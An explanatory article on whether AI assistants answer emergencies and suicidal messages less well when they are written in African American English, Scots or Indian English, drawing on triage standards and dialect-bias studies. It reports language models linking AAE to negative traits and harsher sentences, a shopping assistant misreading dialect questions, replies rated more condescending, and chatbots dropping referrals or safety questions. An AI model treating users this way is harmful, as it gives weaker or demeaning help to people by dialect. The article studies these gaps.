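# Do language model assistants respond more weakly to crises described in stigmatized dialects?

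## What is a stigmatized dialect, and what is crisis escalation?

Language model assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language. People use them for homework and recipes, but also in crises, such as when their father has chest pain, a friend has taken too many pills, or they are thinking about suicide. They write in the English they speak, which for many is a stigmatized dialect, a variety whose speakers others judge to be less educated, credible or competent because of how they talk or write. Researchers have not settled whether these people get weaker help than those who describe the same emergency in standard English, partly because most studies have looked at dialect and crisis response separately.

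Here is one emergency written four ways. The messages are illustrations, and native speakers would find plenty of other ways to put them.

- Standard English: My dad has had chest pain since this morning and he's sweating a lot. He won't go to the hospital. What should I do?
- African American English (AAE): My daddy chest been hurting since this morning and he sweating a lot. He won't go to no hospital. What should I do?
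- Scots: Ma da's chest has been sair since this mornin an he's sweatin an awfy lot. He willnae go tae the hospital. Whit should I dae?
- Indian English: My father is having chest pain since morning and he is sweating a lot. He is not agreeing to go to hospital. What I should do?

The pain, the sweating, the time of onset and the refusal are the same in all four messages. The gap would be large if the assistant answered the standard English message with an instruction to call an ambulance now, without waiting for the father to agree, but answered the AAE message with a paragraph on the many causes of chest pain and a suggestion to see a doctor if it continues. A smaller gap is easier to miss. The assistant might mention an ambulance in both replies, but in the opening line of one and after advice about heartburn in the other, or it might acknowledge the writer's fear in only one. A different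 phone number is not necessarily a gap, because 999 is a better answer than 911 if the assistant takes the Scots writer to be in Scotland.

### Dialect, sociolect and register

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and, in speech, pronunciation. Linguists often call a dialect a sociolect when its speakers share a class, ethnic group or generation, and not just a region. African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, is a sociolect, since speakers in cities as far apart as Oakland and Atlanta share most of its grammar.

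Standard English, the variety used in schools, offices and most published text, is also a dialect in the linguist's sense. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how ChatGPT responds to ten varieties of English, quotes a description of standard language as "abstracted, idealized, homogeneous" and modeled on writing. The paper notes that no real community speaks it and that every variety has more and less standard versions.

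Register is a text's level of formality, which can vary within any dialect. "dads chest hurts really bad, what do i do" has standard English grammar but a very informal register, and a preacher can give a formal sermon in AAE. Researchers can easily confuse dialect with register because so much written dialect comes from casual sources. A comparison of dialect text messages with edited prose, for example, changes both at once. Fleisig and colleagues limited this problem by using informal writing throughout, with Reddit posts for standard American and British English and personal letters for several of the other varieties.

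### The grammar of the three varieties, and where stigma comes from

Dialect grammar has its own rules, but to someone who knows only the standard, it can look like standard grammar with mistakes. According to Fleisig and colleagues' guide for coding each variety, AAE speakers use "be" for things that happen repeatedly, as in "They be waking up too early." A man who "be coughing" coughs often, but may not be coughing now. "Been" can place the start of an event in the distant past, so "They been left" means that they left long ago. Speakers mark that meaning with stress, which writing does not show, so a reader can mistake an old pain for a new one. AAE speakers also leave out forms of "be," as in "She tall," but only where standard English would allow a contraction, so nobody says "I don't know how tall she."

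Scots speakers attach "-nae" or "-na" to a verb to make it negative, as in "willnae" and "didnae." They also use "yon" or "thon" for things farther away than those they call "that." In Scots, a plural noun can take a verb form that standard English reserves for the singular, as in "The men we saw walkin doon the road is comin back," but "they" directly before the verb takes "are." Indian English speakers use the "-ing" form with verbs of having and knowing, as in "Mohan is having two houses." Some use statement word order in direct questions ("What you would like to read?") and question word order in reported ones ("We asked when would you begin").

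These patterns are not inherently worse than the standard ones. Spanish uses double negatives, and Russian omits "be" in the present tense. Standard English also varies between countries. Americans write "the staff is," while the British often write "the staff are," and neither form is stigmatized. Listeners penalize a dialect because of their opinion of its speakers. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on discrimination against speakers of nonstandard varieties in housing, employment, education and criminal justice, and describe dialect as a frequent proxy for race, class or foreign origin.

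Scots and Indian English don't fit the term "stigmatized dialect" neatly, for different reasons. Many linguists class Scots, the Germanic variety of Lowland Scotland, as a separate language, and the United Kingdom recognizes it under the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages. It shades into Scottish English, which is much closer to the standard, and many people switch between the two in a single conversation. Fleisig and colleagues tested Scottish English, and by far the most common local feature in their sample was the occasional borrowed word, such as "Hogmanay" for New Year's Eve. An assistant could handle that well and still respond poorly to a message in full Scots. Within India, fluent English signals education and helps people get into universities and professional jobs. The same speaker may face ridicule on a phone call to Britain or the United States, or from Indians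 who regard local usage as a poor copy of British English. So whether a dialect carries stigma depends on who is reading, and it isn't clear which readers an assistant has learned from.

### The parts of crisis escalation

Crisis escalation is the part of a response that recognizes danger and directs the person toward urgent help. Its five components relate to three qualities that researchers can measure when comparing dialects.

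| Component | In a good reply to the chest pain message | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Treats the pain and sweating as a possible heart attack | Underlies all three |
| Stating urgency | Call now, even if he objects | Urgency |
| Naming a reachable service | The local emergency number | Specificity |
| Giving steps for the meantime | Stay with him, keep him resting, unlock the door | Specificity |
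| Acknowledging the person | A sentence about how frightening this is, and about his refusal | Empathy |

Specificity is whether the reply names a service the person can use and a next step. Urgency is how soon the person should act, which clinical triage scales try to set for each kind of case. Empathy is whether the reply acknowledges what the person wrote and feels. In a suicidal crisis, that acknowledgment is part of the help. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm lists making people feel heard, reducing isolation and helping them regulate their emotions among the things critical to stabilizing a crisis.

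A reply can be strong on one quality and weak on another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear at once, gives five grounding exercises to do right away, and names 988, the US crisis line, with its hours. But it expresses only mild urgency when it asks whether the user would feel okay talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor. That may suit someone who is terrified but in no immediate danger. It would be a failure in a reply to someone with pills in their hand, even if the rest of the message were warm.

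In practice, chatbots also sometimes carry out one component of escalation without another. In September 2026 Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Clinicians wrote the opening disclosures, which ranged from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intent to die that day. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of those referrals named a specific resource. Only 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. The scripted user then declined the help, and the chatbots responded in different ways. In one exchange, Claude Opus 5 kept asking about safety but stopped referring the user to anyone else. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through nearly every refusal, but it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies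 after the user changed the subject.

The near-perfect referral rate came from scripts in English, mostly as plain as "I have thought about killing myself," with a simulated user who had no background or persona. If almost every reply to a message like that contains a referral, counting referrals alone can reveal little about differences between dialects. Dialect could still affect the urgency, interim steps or tone of a reply, or whether the assistant recognizes the danger at all when the writer is less direct.

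### How an assistant produces a crisis reply

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, mostly in standard English and especially American English. They then train it on judgments of what a good answer looks like. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company defines "appropriate" partly from human feedback and partly from data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. OpenAI had psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors write ideal replies to mental health messages and rate the model's replies. On Claude.ai, Anthropic also gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and includes guidance on sensitive subjects.

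Systems separate from the assistant control some of what the user sees. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggers a banner with helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly." OpenAI also uses classifiers to block ChatGPT responses that go against its safety training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that these classifiers have failed to block some content, usually because they underestimated its severity.

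Dialect could therefore matter at two points, because either the assistant or the classifier might misjudge a message, though each could make up for the other's mistake. A test like Nepal and colleagues' audit, which reached the model directly through a developer's interface, captures the assistant's reply but misses the banner. The banner probably makes no difference for the father with chest pain, since Anthropic describes it as a response to emotional distress, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so he would have to rely on the reply alone.

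### Who turns to chatbots in distress

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that only 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Less acute health questions are far more common. KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health in the past year and 16% about their mental health. Sixteen percent of all adults had used one to help decide whether to seek medical care, a decision close to the one in the chest pain message. Most users said that wanting a quick answer was a major reason. About one in five said they could not afford a provider, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

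People in serious distress seem especially likely to turn to generative AI for help. In one study, almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress had done so (Gawel, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, 2026). Figures vary widely by country and by the question asked. In England, nearly 3% of adolescents in a survey had used chatbots for mental health support, and use was markedly higher among marginalized and vulnerable young people (Sandle, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, 2026).

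Black Americans are among the heavier users of AI for mental health advice. In KFF's poll, 21% of Black adults had sought such advice from AI in the past year, compared with 12% of white adults. Use for physical health did not differ by race. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About a fifth had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Among those who had, the odds of doing so at least monthly were 5.45 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents.

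That odds ratio is imprecise because it rests on only 16 of the 94 Black respondents, those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66. An odds ratio also overstates the ratio between two percentages when the behavior is common. If 40% of white users asked monthly, an odds ratio of 5.45 would put Black users at about 78%, roughly double. Black respondents were also no more likely than white ones to have ever asked a chatbot for such advice. The safest reading is that some Black teenagers and young adults rely on chatbots often, though we can't tell from the survey how often. Among all young people who used chatbots for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody, so a poor reply could easily go unnoticed.

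Both surveys report results by race, not by dialect. Many Black Americans do not use AAE, or use it with family but type in something closer to standard English, and some AAE speakers are not Black. We don't know how many crisis messages assistants receive in AAE, Scots or Indian English.

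## What response do clinical standards call for?

We can only call a reply too weak if we have some idea of how strong it should have been. Clinicians have standards for deciding how soon a patient needs care (triage) and how to respond to someone who is suicidal. Under-triage means treating a patient as less urgent than the clinical facts warrant, and over-triage means treating them as more urgent. Nobody wrote these standards for chatbots, and some parts apply to a typed message much better than others.

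### The Emergency Severity Index

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale where level 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) lists four decisions that the nurse makes in order.

The first question is whether the patient immediately needs a lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, a shock to the heart, or naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. If so, the patient is level 1 and the sorting stops. Someone who is unresponsive after an overdose is level 1.

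If the answer is no, the nurse decides whether the situation is high-risk. A patient is level 2 if they could easily get worse, are newly confused or lethargic, or are in severe pain or distress. Examples include signs of a stroke, chest pain that may come from the heart, and active suicidal thoughts. The nurse considers level 2 for a pain score of 7 out of 10 or more but doesn't have to assign it. A patient with an injured ankle may truthfully report 10 out of 10 and still be safe to wait with ice and a painkiller, while severe pain from a kidney stone or a sickle cell crisis is level 2.

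For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of hospital resources the patient will need. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. All laboratory tests together count as one resource, an X-ray counts as another, and a prescription or crutches count as none. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and considers moving the patient to a more urgent level. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen level below 92% would be a reason to consider it.

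The first two decisions are the easiest to apply in a chat, because they depend largely on things a frightened relative can describe. The third is about the hospital's workload, and the fourth usually needs equipment. So levels 1 and 2 translate fairly directly into "get emergency help now," but levels 3 to 5 are harder to turn into advice for someone at home. The ESI also sets no time limits, whereas Australian, Canadian and British scales tie each level to how long the patient can wait for a doctor.

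### Triage by telephone

A telephone triage nurse's position is closer to an assistant's, because the nurse can't see or examine the patient. In England, NHS 111 call handlers and some ambulance services use a program called NHS Pathways. Most of the 111 handlers are not clinicians. They ask scripted questions, beginning with those that rule out an immediate threat to life, and finish with a type of service and a deadline, such as an ambulance now or a family doctor within a day. Many American nurse lines use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, which are organized by symptom. The nurse asks the most urgent questions first, and the first "yes" generally decides where the caller should go and how soon. Because these systems attach a time to the advice, they are a better model than the ESI for scoring the urgency of an assistant's advice.

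How urgently someone needs care depends on the onset, duration and severity of their symptoms and on any danger signs. For example, a headache that reaches full force within moments suggests bleeding around the brain and needs immediate evaluation, even if the pain has since eased. A headache that builds more slowly is an emergency if it comes with fever, vomiting, a stiff neck or confusion. Without those signs, a moderate headache that has lasted two days can often wait for an appointment.

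Severity is the hardest of the four to judge from text. In an emergency department, the nurse checks the patient's report of pain against what they can observe. On the phone, a nurse can hear whether someone is too breathless to say more than two or three words at a time, which the Emergency Nurses Association lists as a sign of respiratory distress. In a chat, short fragments may only mean the person is typing quickly. A telephone nurse also asks several questions before deciding, while an assistant often gives advice after a single message. The writer's choice of words therefore matters more in a chat than at a triage desk.

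### Working through the chest pain message

The father has had chest pain since this morning, is sweating a lot and won't go to the hospital. Nothing in the message shows that he is unresponsive or struggling to breathe, so the facts don't put him at level 1. But the handbook's first example of a high-risk situation is active chest pain that could be acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. That makes him level 2, and the nurse would not need to estimate resources.

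"Chest pain" is the main reason to treat this case as urgent. "Since this morning" means the pain is recent and hasn't gone away. "Sweating a lot" strengthens the suspicion, since moist skin is one of the signs triage nurses use to check quickly whether a patient is stable. His refusal doesn't lower the urgency, but it changes what the family needs to hear about the next few minutes. For someone at home, the defensible advice is to call an ambulance now. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor if the pain continues would under-triage him.

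Dialect could most easily obscure when a symptom began. "His chest been hurting since this morning" is clear because it includes the time of onset. Without "since this morning," whether the pain was recent or old would depend on the stress on "been," which isn't written, so an assistant could recognize every word and still get the onset wrong. A nurse would ask when the pain began, but would not wait for certainty before acting. The handbook advises assuming that a patient's confusion is new if nobody knows their history. An assistant could sensibly make the same assumption about chest pain of unclear onset.

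### The questions and cut-offs for suicide risk

The best-known screening tool for suicide risk in the United States is the short version of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The emergency department form, the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen with Triage Points for Emergency Department*, has six questions. The clinician first asks whether, in the past month, the person has wished to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up, and whether they have had actual thoughts of killing themselves. If they have had thoughts of killing themselves, the clinician asks whether they have considered how they might do it, had some intention of acting, or worked out the details. The clinician asks everyone the sixth question, which is whether they have ever done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life. This includes acts that stopped short,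 such as taking out pills without swallowing any.

The emergency department form specifies an action for each answer. A companion document, the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *SAFE-T Protocol with C-SSRS (Columbia Risk and Protective Factors)*, adds the risk levels.

| Most serious "yes" | Risk level | Next step in an emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2: wish to be dead, or thoughts of suicide | Low | Mental health referral at discharge |
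| 3: thoughts of a method | Moderate | Mental health referral at discharge |
| 4 or 5: some intent, with or without a plan | High | Notify a physician or mental health staff immediately; take safety precautions |
| 6: behavior more than three months ago | Moderate | Mental health referral at discharge |
| 6: behavior within three months | High | Notify a physician or mental health staff immediately; take safety precautions |

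Thinking about a method raises the risk label from low to moderate but doesn't change what an emergency department does. The most important cut-off is between "I have thought about how" and "I have thought about doing it, and part of me means to," which may differ by a few words in ordinary conversation.

The Columbia levels also don't match the ESI levels. A nurse could place someone with suicidal thoughts at ESI level 2, among the most urgent patients in the waiting room, and the same person could then screen as low risk on the Columbia scale. Both ratings can be correct because the ESI determines how soon a clinician sees the person, while the Columbia scale helps decide what happens afterward. But the right chatbot response to a given message would depend on which scale researchers used for scoring.

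Crisis lines must settle a narrower question, whether someone may die very soon. Under the 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, counselors must ask everyone whether they have had suicidal thoughts in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. In a chat, they should ask within roughly the first five to seven messages. A person is at imminent risk if the counselor believes the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. Counselors may conclude this when a person wants to die, intends to die and is capable of acting on that intent. An attempt is in progress if the person has already done something to kill themselves, or something that could be lethal whatever its purpose.

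Neither finding automatically means sending the police or an ambulance. Counselors must first try to work out a plan with the person, and involuntary intervention is a last resort. The line between imminent and lesser risk is still being revised. *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024), from Vibrant Emotional Health, the organization that administers 988, calls for centers to record imminent risk consistently and for continued testing of its definition.

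### What safety planning adds

Once screening has established how worried to be, a safety plan gives the person specific steps to take. *Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England's 2025 guidance for all mental health practitioners in England, describes a widely used six-step plan developed by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. The person lists their warning signs, ways of coping that have worked before, people or places that offer distraction, people they can ask for help, and professional services. The last step is to make their surroundings safer, for instance by having someone else look after their medication.

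By this standard, giving a phone number is one part of one step. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for AI companies from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, note that "call 988" is not in itself a safety plan. An assistant could give two writers the same number but help only one of them move pills out of reach.

The English guidance also gives advice about language that is relevant to dialect, though it doesn't discuss dialect directly. It recommends reflecting the person's own words, avoiding jargon, and trying to work out what they mean by generalizations and metaphors such as "there's not much point any longer." It warns that people in great distress are likely to be less articulate than usual. Practitioners following this advice would ask about an unfamiliar phrase instead of passing over it. They wouldn't necessarily imitate the person's dialect, since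 doing so could come across as mockery.

### Working through a suicidal message

Suppose someone writes, "I can't do this anymore. Last night I got my pills out and sat looking at them. Then I put them back."

The first sentence might express a wish to be dead, which would be a "yes" to the first Columbia question, or it might be about a job or a marriage. Either way, the second sentence indicates high risk, because taking out pills without swallowing any is one of the Columbia form's examples of suicidal behavior, and it happened well within the past three months. An emergency department would notify a physician or mental health staff at once. If the same act had happened four months ago, the response would have been a referral at discharge, so misreading the tense could weaken the response considerably.

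The 988 criteria give a less complete answer. The writer seems to have the means and has probably felt a desire to die, and nothing suggests an attempt in progress. But putting the pills back leaves their present intent unclear, so a counselor would need to ask about it. A defensible reply from an assistant would ask directly whether the writer has taken anything today and whether they intend to act tonight. It would also name a crisis line to contact now and suggest that someone stay with them and hold on to the pills. If the writer had already swallowed some, the reply would instead advise calling an ambulance.

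The triage decision depends on a few words. An assistant that responded to "I can't do this anymore" but missed "got my pills out" could produce a kind, well-written reply with a hotline number and still underestimate how urgently the writer needs help.

### Do risk levels predict anything?

Clinicians disagree about whether they should sort suicidal people into risk levels. NHS England calls the practice "unacceptable." Of the 17 people who die by suicide each day in the UK, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk when they last saw them. NHS England's guidance builds on a 2022 guideline in which the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians not to use risk scales or levels to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment after self-harm.

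The ratings can still be informative despite the alarming four-in-five figure. If staff rate nearly everyone as low risk, most deaths can occur in that group even when the high-risk group is in much more danger. Death rates for each group are more informative. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that followed patients for an average of just over five years. In the high-risk groups 5.5% died by suicide, compared with 0.9% in the lower-risk groups. If 200 of 1,000 patients were rated high risk, those rates would mean about 11 suicides among them and seven among the other 800. People rated high risk are therefore in greater danger, but a large share of the deaths occur outside that group, and about 94% of those rated high risk do not die by suicide. The studies varied a great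 deal, and newer ones did no better than older ones.

Results for the Columbia screen are similar over a much shorter period. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022) covers 18,684 patients who came to Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department. Thirteen died by suicide within a week. The best cut-off was a "yes" to thoughts of a method or anything more serious, which identified 56.5% of those deaths and correctly excluded 75.6% of the other patients. Of the 3,776 patients who scored at or above it, seven died within the week. The study may understate how well the screen works, because the hospital immediately admitted about half of the patients with high-risk answers, which may have prevented some deaths. The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only 13 deaths.

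Changing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* tested four other scales on 3,962 people treated for self-harm. One scale rated 12 of the 18 people who died within six months as low risk, and another rated 15 of them as low risk. The other two scales missed only two and four of the 18, but they did so by flagging more than 80% of everyone in the study.

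Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, also criticize the ban on risk levels. They object that NICE's evidence review included only two studies, neither of which tested whether using a risk tool changed patient outcomes. NICE relied mainly on its committee's experience, and NHS England then extended the advice to all mental health patients without a new review. Fazel has helped develop rival prediction tools, but the complaint about the evidence still holds. He and Seyedsalehi don't want services to adopt untested tools either, and they argue for trials.

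This dispute is mainly about forecasting, and about denying care to people whom a scale rates as low risk. It applies much less to someone who says they intend to die tonight. NHS England objects to risk levels but still tells practitioners to take urgent action when safety requires it. Researchers comparing dialects can avoid most of the controversy by scoring whether the reply responds to what the person disclosed, without judging whether the person was truly going to die.

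### When more escalation does harm

An assistant should not send everybody to the emergency department, because a needless visit means a long wait, perhaps a large bill in the United States, and a busier department for other patients. Crowding also makes triage worse. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign triage levels based on the beds available, and colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient. For chest pain with sweating, however, these drawbacks are small compared with the danger.

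The balance is less clear for suicidal thoughts, because an intervention can take away the person's freedom and may discourage them from speaking up again. NHS England notes that fear of hospitalization often prevents people from disclosing suicidal feelings. The 988 policy recommends that a supervisor review each dispatch of emergency services, partly to find out whether something less invasive would have worked. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all nonconsensual interventions. Trans Lifeline is an advocacy group that runs its own hotline, and its report draws mainly on the experiences of people who sought help, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

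These harms fall more heavily on some groups. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people, including some with experience of suicidal crises, that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hold. In England, hospitals detain Black people under the Mental Health Act at more than three times the rate for white people, according to official statistics. A Black writer may therefore face greater harm from an unnecessary emergency call, and an assistant that escalated every message in AAE would not be treating AAE writers well.

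Assistants can't send the police. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement, so any harm from over-escalation depends on the user or someone close to them following the assistant's advice. An assistant can also put people off by responding to a passing dark thought with only emergency numbers.

### How well do nurses and hospitals do?

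Human triage is not very accurate, even with a standard method. Studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, including a study at four Swiss hospitals, found that nurses assigned the correct ESI level 59% of the time. Accuracy was about 43% for deciding whether a patient is high-risk, which is the decision that settles the chest pain case. Experience doesn't necessarily help, since one study found that more experienced nurses tended to under-triage and less experienced ones to over-triage.

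The errors also vary by race. The handbook cites four studies that found under-triage in minority patients, including one on chest pain that covered visits from 1997 to 2006. In another study, nurses in the Veterans Affairs health system gave Black patients less urgent scores than white patients, and the gap was larger for Black men than for Black women. A less urgent score could reflect a milder illness, so these comparisons are most convincing when researchers can check how sick the patients turned out to be.

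The largest study compared more than five million emergency visits. According to Zhang's (2026) summary in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, nurses mistriaged about a third of high-acuity cases, and Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be under-triaged. The 41% figure combines race and sex, so we can't attribute all of it to race. It is also a relative difference. If nurses under-triaged 10 in 100 white women, they would under-triage about 14 in 100 Black men, but if the rate for white women were 1 in 100, the gap would be less than half a percentage point.

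Language may affect which patients hospitals identify as suicidal. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* describes a study in which 4% of 3,712 trauma patients answered "yes" to at least one Columbia suicide screening question. Those patients were more likely to be white, to speak English as their primary language and to have insurance. Patients outside these groups may have been suicidal less often, but they may also have understood the questions differently or had more reason to fear what would happen if they said yes.

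These figures are a useful baseline for an assistant but a poor target, because an assistant that matched the average nurse would still miss many emergencies and might reproduce the same racial gap. The figures also don't isolate the effect of dialect. They compare patients by race or primary language, and a triage nurse sees a patient's face while hearing how they talk. A test on chatbots can use typed messages that differ only in dialect.

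## What have tests of dialect bias found?

Researchers have used tweets, shopping questions, personal letters and exam questions to compare how language models handle different varieties of English. None of the main tests involved an emergency, but they can show whether models react to dialect and which parts of a crisis reply that reaction might weaken.

### Judging people by their dialect

Much later work builds on an experiment by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched guise, a method in which linguists play recordings of different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models written text instead, including 2,019 tweets in AAE and a standard English translation of each. One AAE text began "I be so happy when I wake up from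 a bad dream," and its translation began "I am so happy."

The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says [the text] tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various next words. If "lazy" is more probable after the AAE text than after its translation, the model associates AAE with laziness, even without any mention of race.

The researchers tested 12 models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. The words that the older models associated most strongly with African American English (AAE) included "ignorant," "lazy" and "stupid," which Americans had also chosen to describe Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions. The models also matched AAE writers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or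 economist.

In a mock trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models favored conviction 68.7% of the time for AAE and 62.1% for standard English. In another, the models chose between life in prison and death for a defendant who had committed first-degree murder. They favored death 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

Larger models processed AAE more accurately but showed more of this hidden prejudice. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5's direct statements about African Americans more positive than those of its predecessor, GPT-3, but had no clear effect on its associations with AAE.

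An assistant can answer a crisis message without judging what kind of person the writer is. The father with chest pain needs an ambulance whether or not the model associates his child's English with laziness. Hofmann and colleagues' result would matter here if such associations made the model take reported symptoms less seriously, which is plausible, but they did not test this. Dialect could also influence decisions unusually easily in their mock trials because the text had no bearing on guilt, whereas a message about chest pain and sweating gives the model a strong reason to recommend urgent care in any dialect.

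### Did the paired tweets differ only in dialect?

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, argue that the paired tweets are not true matched pairs. Online workers without training in linguistics wrote the standard versions. Their instructions described standard English as the language of professional communication and told them to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. The standard versions were therefore more formal than the originals. In one case, a blunt brush-off in the AAE tweet became "I would request you that you stop."

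The workers were supposed to keep all swear words except the n-word. But Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more of them in the AAE tweet than in its translation in over 10% of pairs. Models tend to respond more negatively to abusive language, so some of the apparent dialect bias could be a reaction to profanity.

Hofmann and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They repeated their experiments with 2,000 AAE tweets and 2,000 standard English tweets that were not translations of each other, so both sets were ordinary social media writing. This is close to the comparison Harvey and colleagues recommend, and the results were similar overall to the original ones. However, the two sets of tweets may differ in topic as well as dialect, which makes the comparison less clear. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors,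 and concluded that the models were not simply reacting to any dialect or any departure from standard English.

The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. It also applies to a later paper, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), which used tweets from the same collection of pairs. That paper found that three newer models also rated AAE tweets more negatively, especially when they were given both versions together.

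### A shopping assistant that misread questions

Harvey and colleagues tested whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gives worse service to people who write in a dialect. They started with questions that Amazon suggests or that shoppers have asked, such as whether a jacket is machine washable. To rewrite these in AAE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, they used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies documented dialect grammar rules to standard English. They also varied each question across four styles, from properly punctuated to lowercase with typos, and entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's app.

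Rufus gave more wrong answers to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to questions in standard English. It was also more likely to express uncertainty or ask for clarification when the question was in Indian or Singaporean English. Typos made the problem worse, because Rufus had more trouble understanding misspelled questions when they were also in one of these dialects.

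Much of the trouble came from questions that omitted "is." When a question about a specific product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). Without it, Rufus failed in 25 of 36 (69%). Asked "This jacket machine washable?", it searched for other jackets instead of answering.

AAE speakers might leave out the same word in a crisis, as in "he sweating a lot." But the 69% failure rate probably doesn't apply to a general assistant. Rufus can either answer a question or run a product search, and a question without a verb looks much like a list of search terms. The classifiers that scan messages for signs of suicide are a closer parallel, since they also sort messages before anyone sees the result. The finding about typos may apply more widely, because frightened people often type quickly and don't correct their mistakes.

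### Ten varieties, rated by their own speakers

Most tests of dialect bias focus on African American English (AAE). Fleisig and colleagues provide the best evidence on Scottish and Indian English, because they asked native speakers of ten varieties to judge ChatGPT's replies to messages in their own variety. The messages covered everyday matters such as travel plans and family news. At least 11 people per variety rated the replies on five-point scales for nine qualities, including stereotyping, condescension, comprehension and warmth.

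GPT-3.5's replies to the eight nonstandard varieties scored on average 19% worse than its replies to standard American and British English for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. These percentages compare average ratings, not the share of replies with each problem. If replies to standard English averaged 2 out of 5 for demeaning content, a 25% gap would put the others at 2.5.

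The researchers also counted distinctive local features, such as vocabulary and grammar, in the messages and in GPT-3.5's replies. The table gives the number in the replies as a percentage of the number in the messages, along with the ratings that stood out for each variety.

| Variety | Local features kept | Notable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | Baseline |
| Standard British | 72% | Baseline |
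| Indian | 16% | Among the most demeaning and stereotyping; most formal; least warm and friendly |
| Nigerian | 13% | Among the most stereotyping; about as natural as the baseline |
| Kenyan | 10% | None |
| Irish | 4% | Among the most stereotyping, but warmest and among the least demeaning |
| AAE | 3% | Among the least demeaning; less natural |
| Scottish | 3% | Less natural |
| Singaporean | 3% | Among the most condescending; less natural |
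| Jamaican | 2% | Among the most demeaning and condescending; least formal |

Speakers of all eight nonstandard varieties found the replies more condescending than speakers of the standard varieties did. Replies to every nonstandard variety except AAE also showed more stereotyping. The exception surprised Fleisig and colleagues, given the earlier evidence of bias against AAE. However, replies to nonstandard varieties seemed about 10% more respectful, perhaps because people associate standard English with politeness.

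Different people rated each variety, and the messages were not translations of one another, so some of the gaps could come from stricter raters or from the messages' content. But native speakers are best placed to notice condescension in a reply to their own variety.

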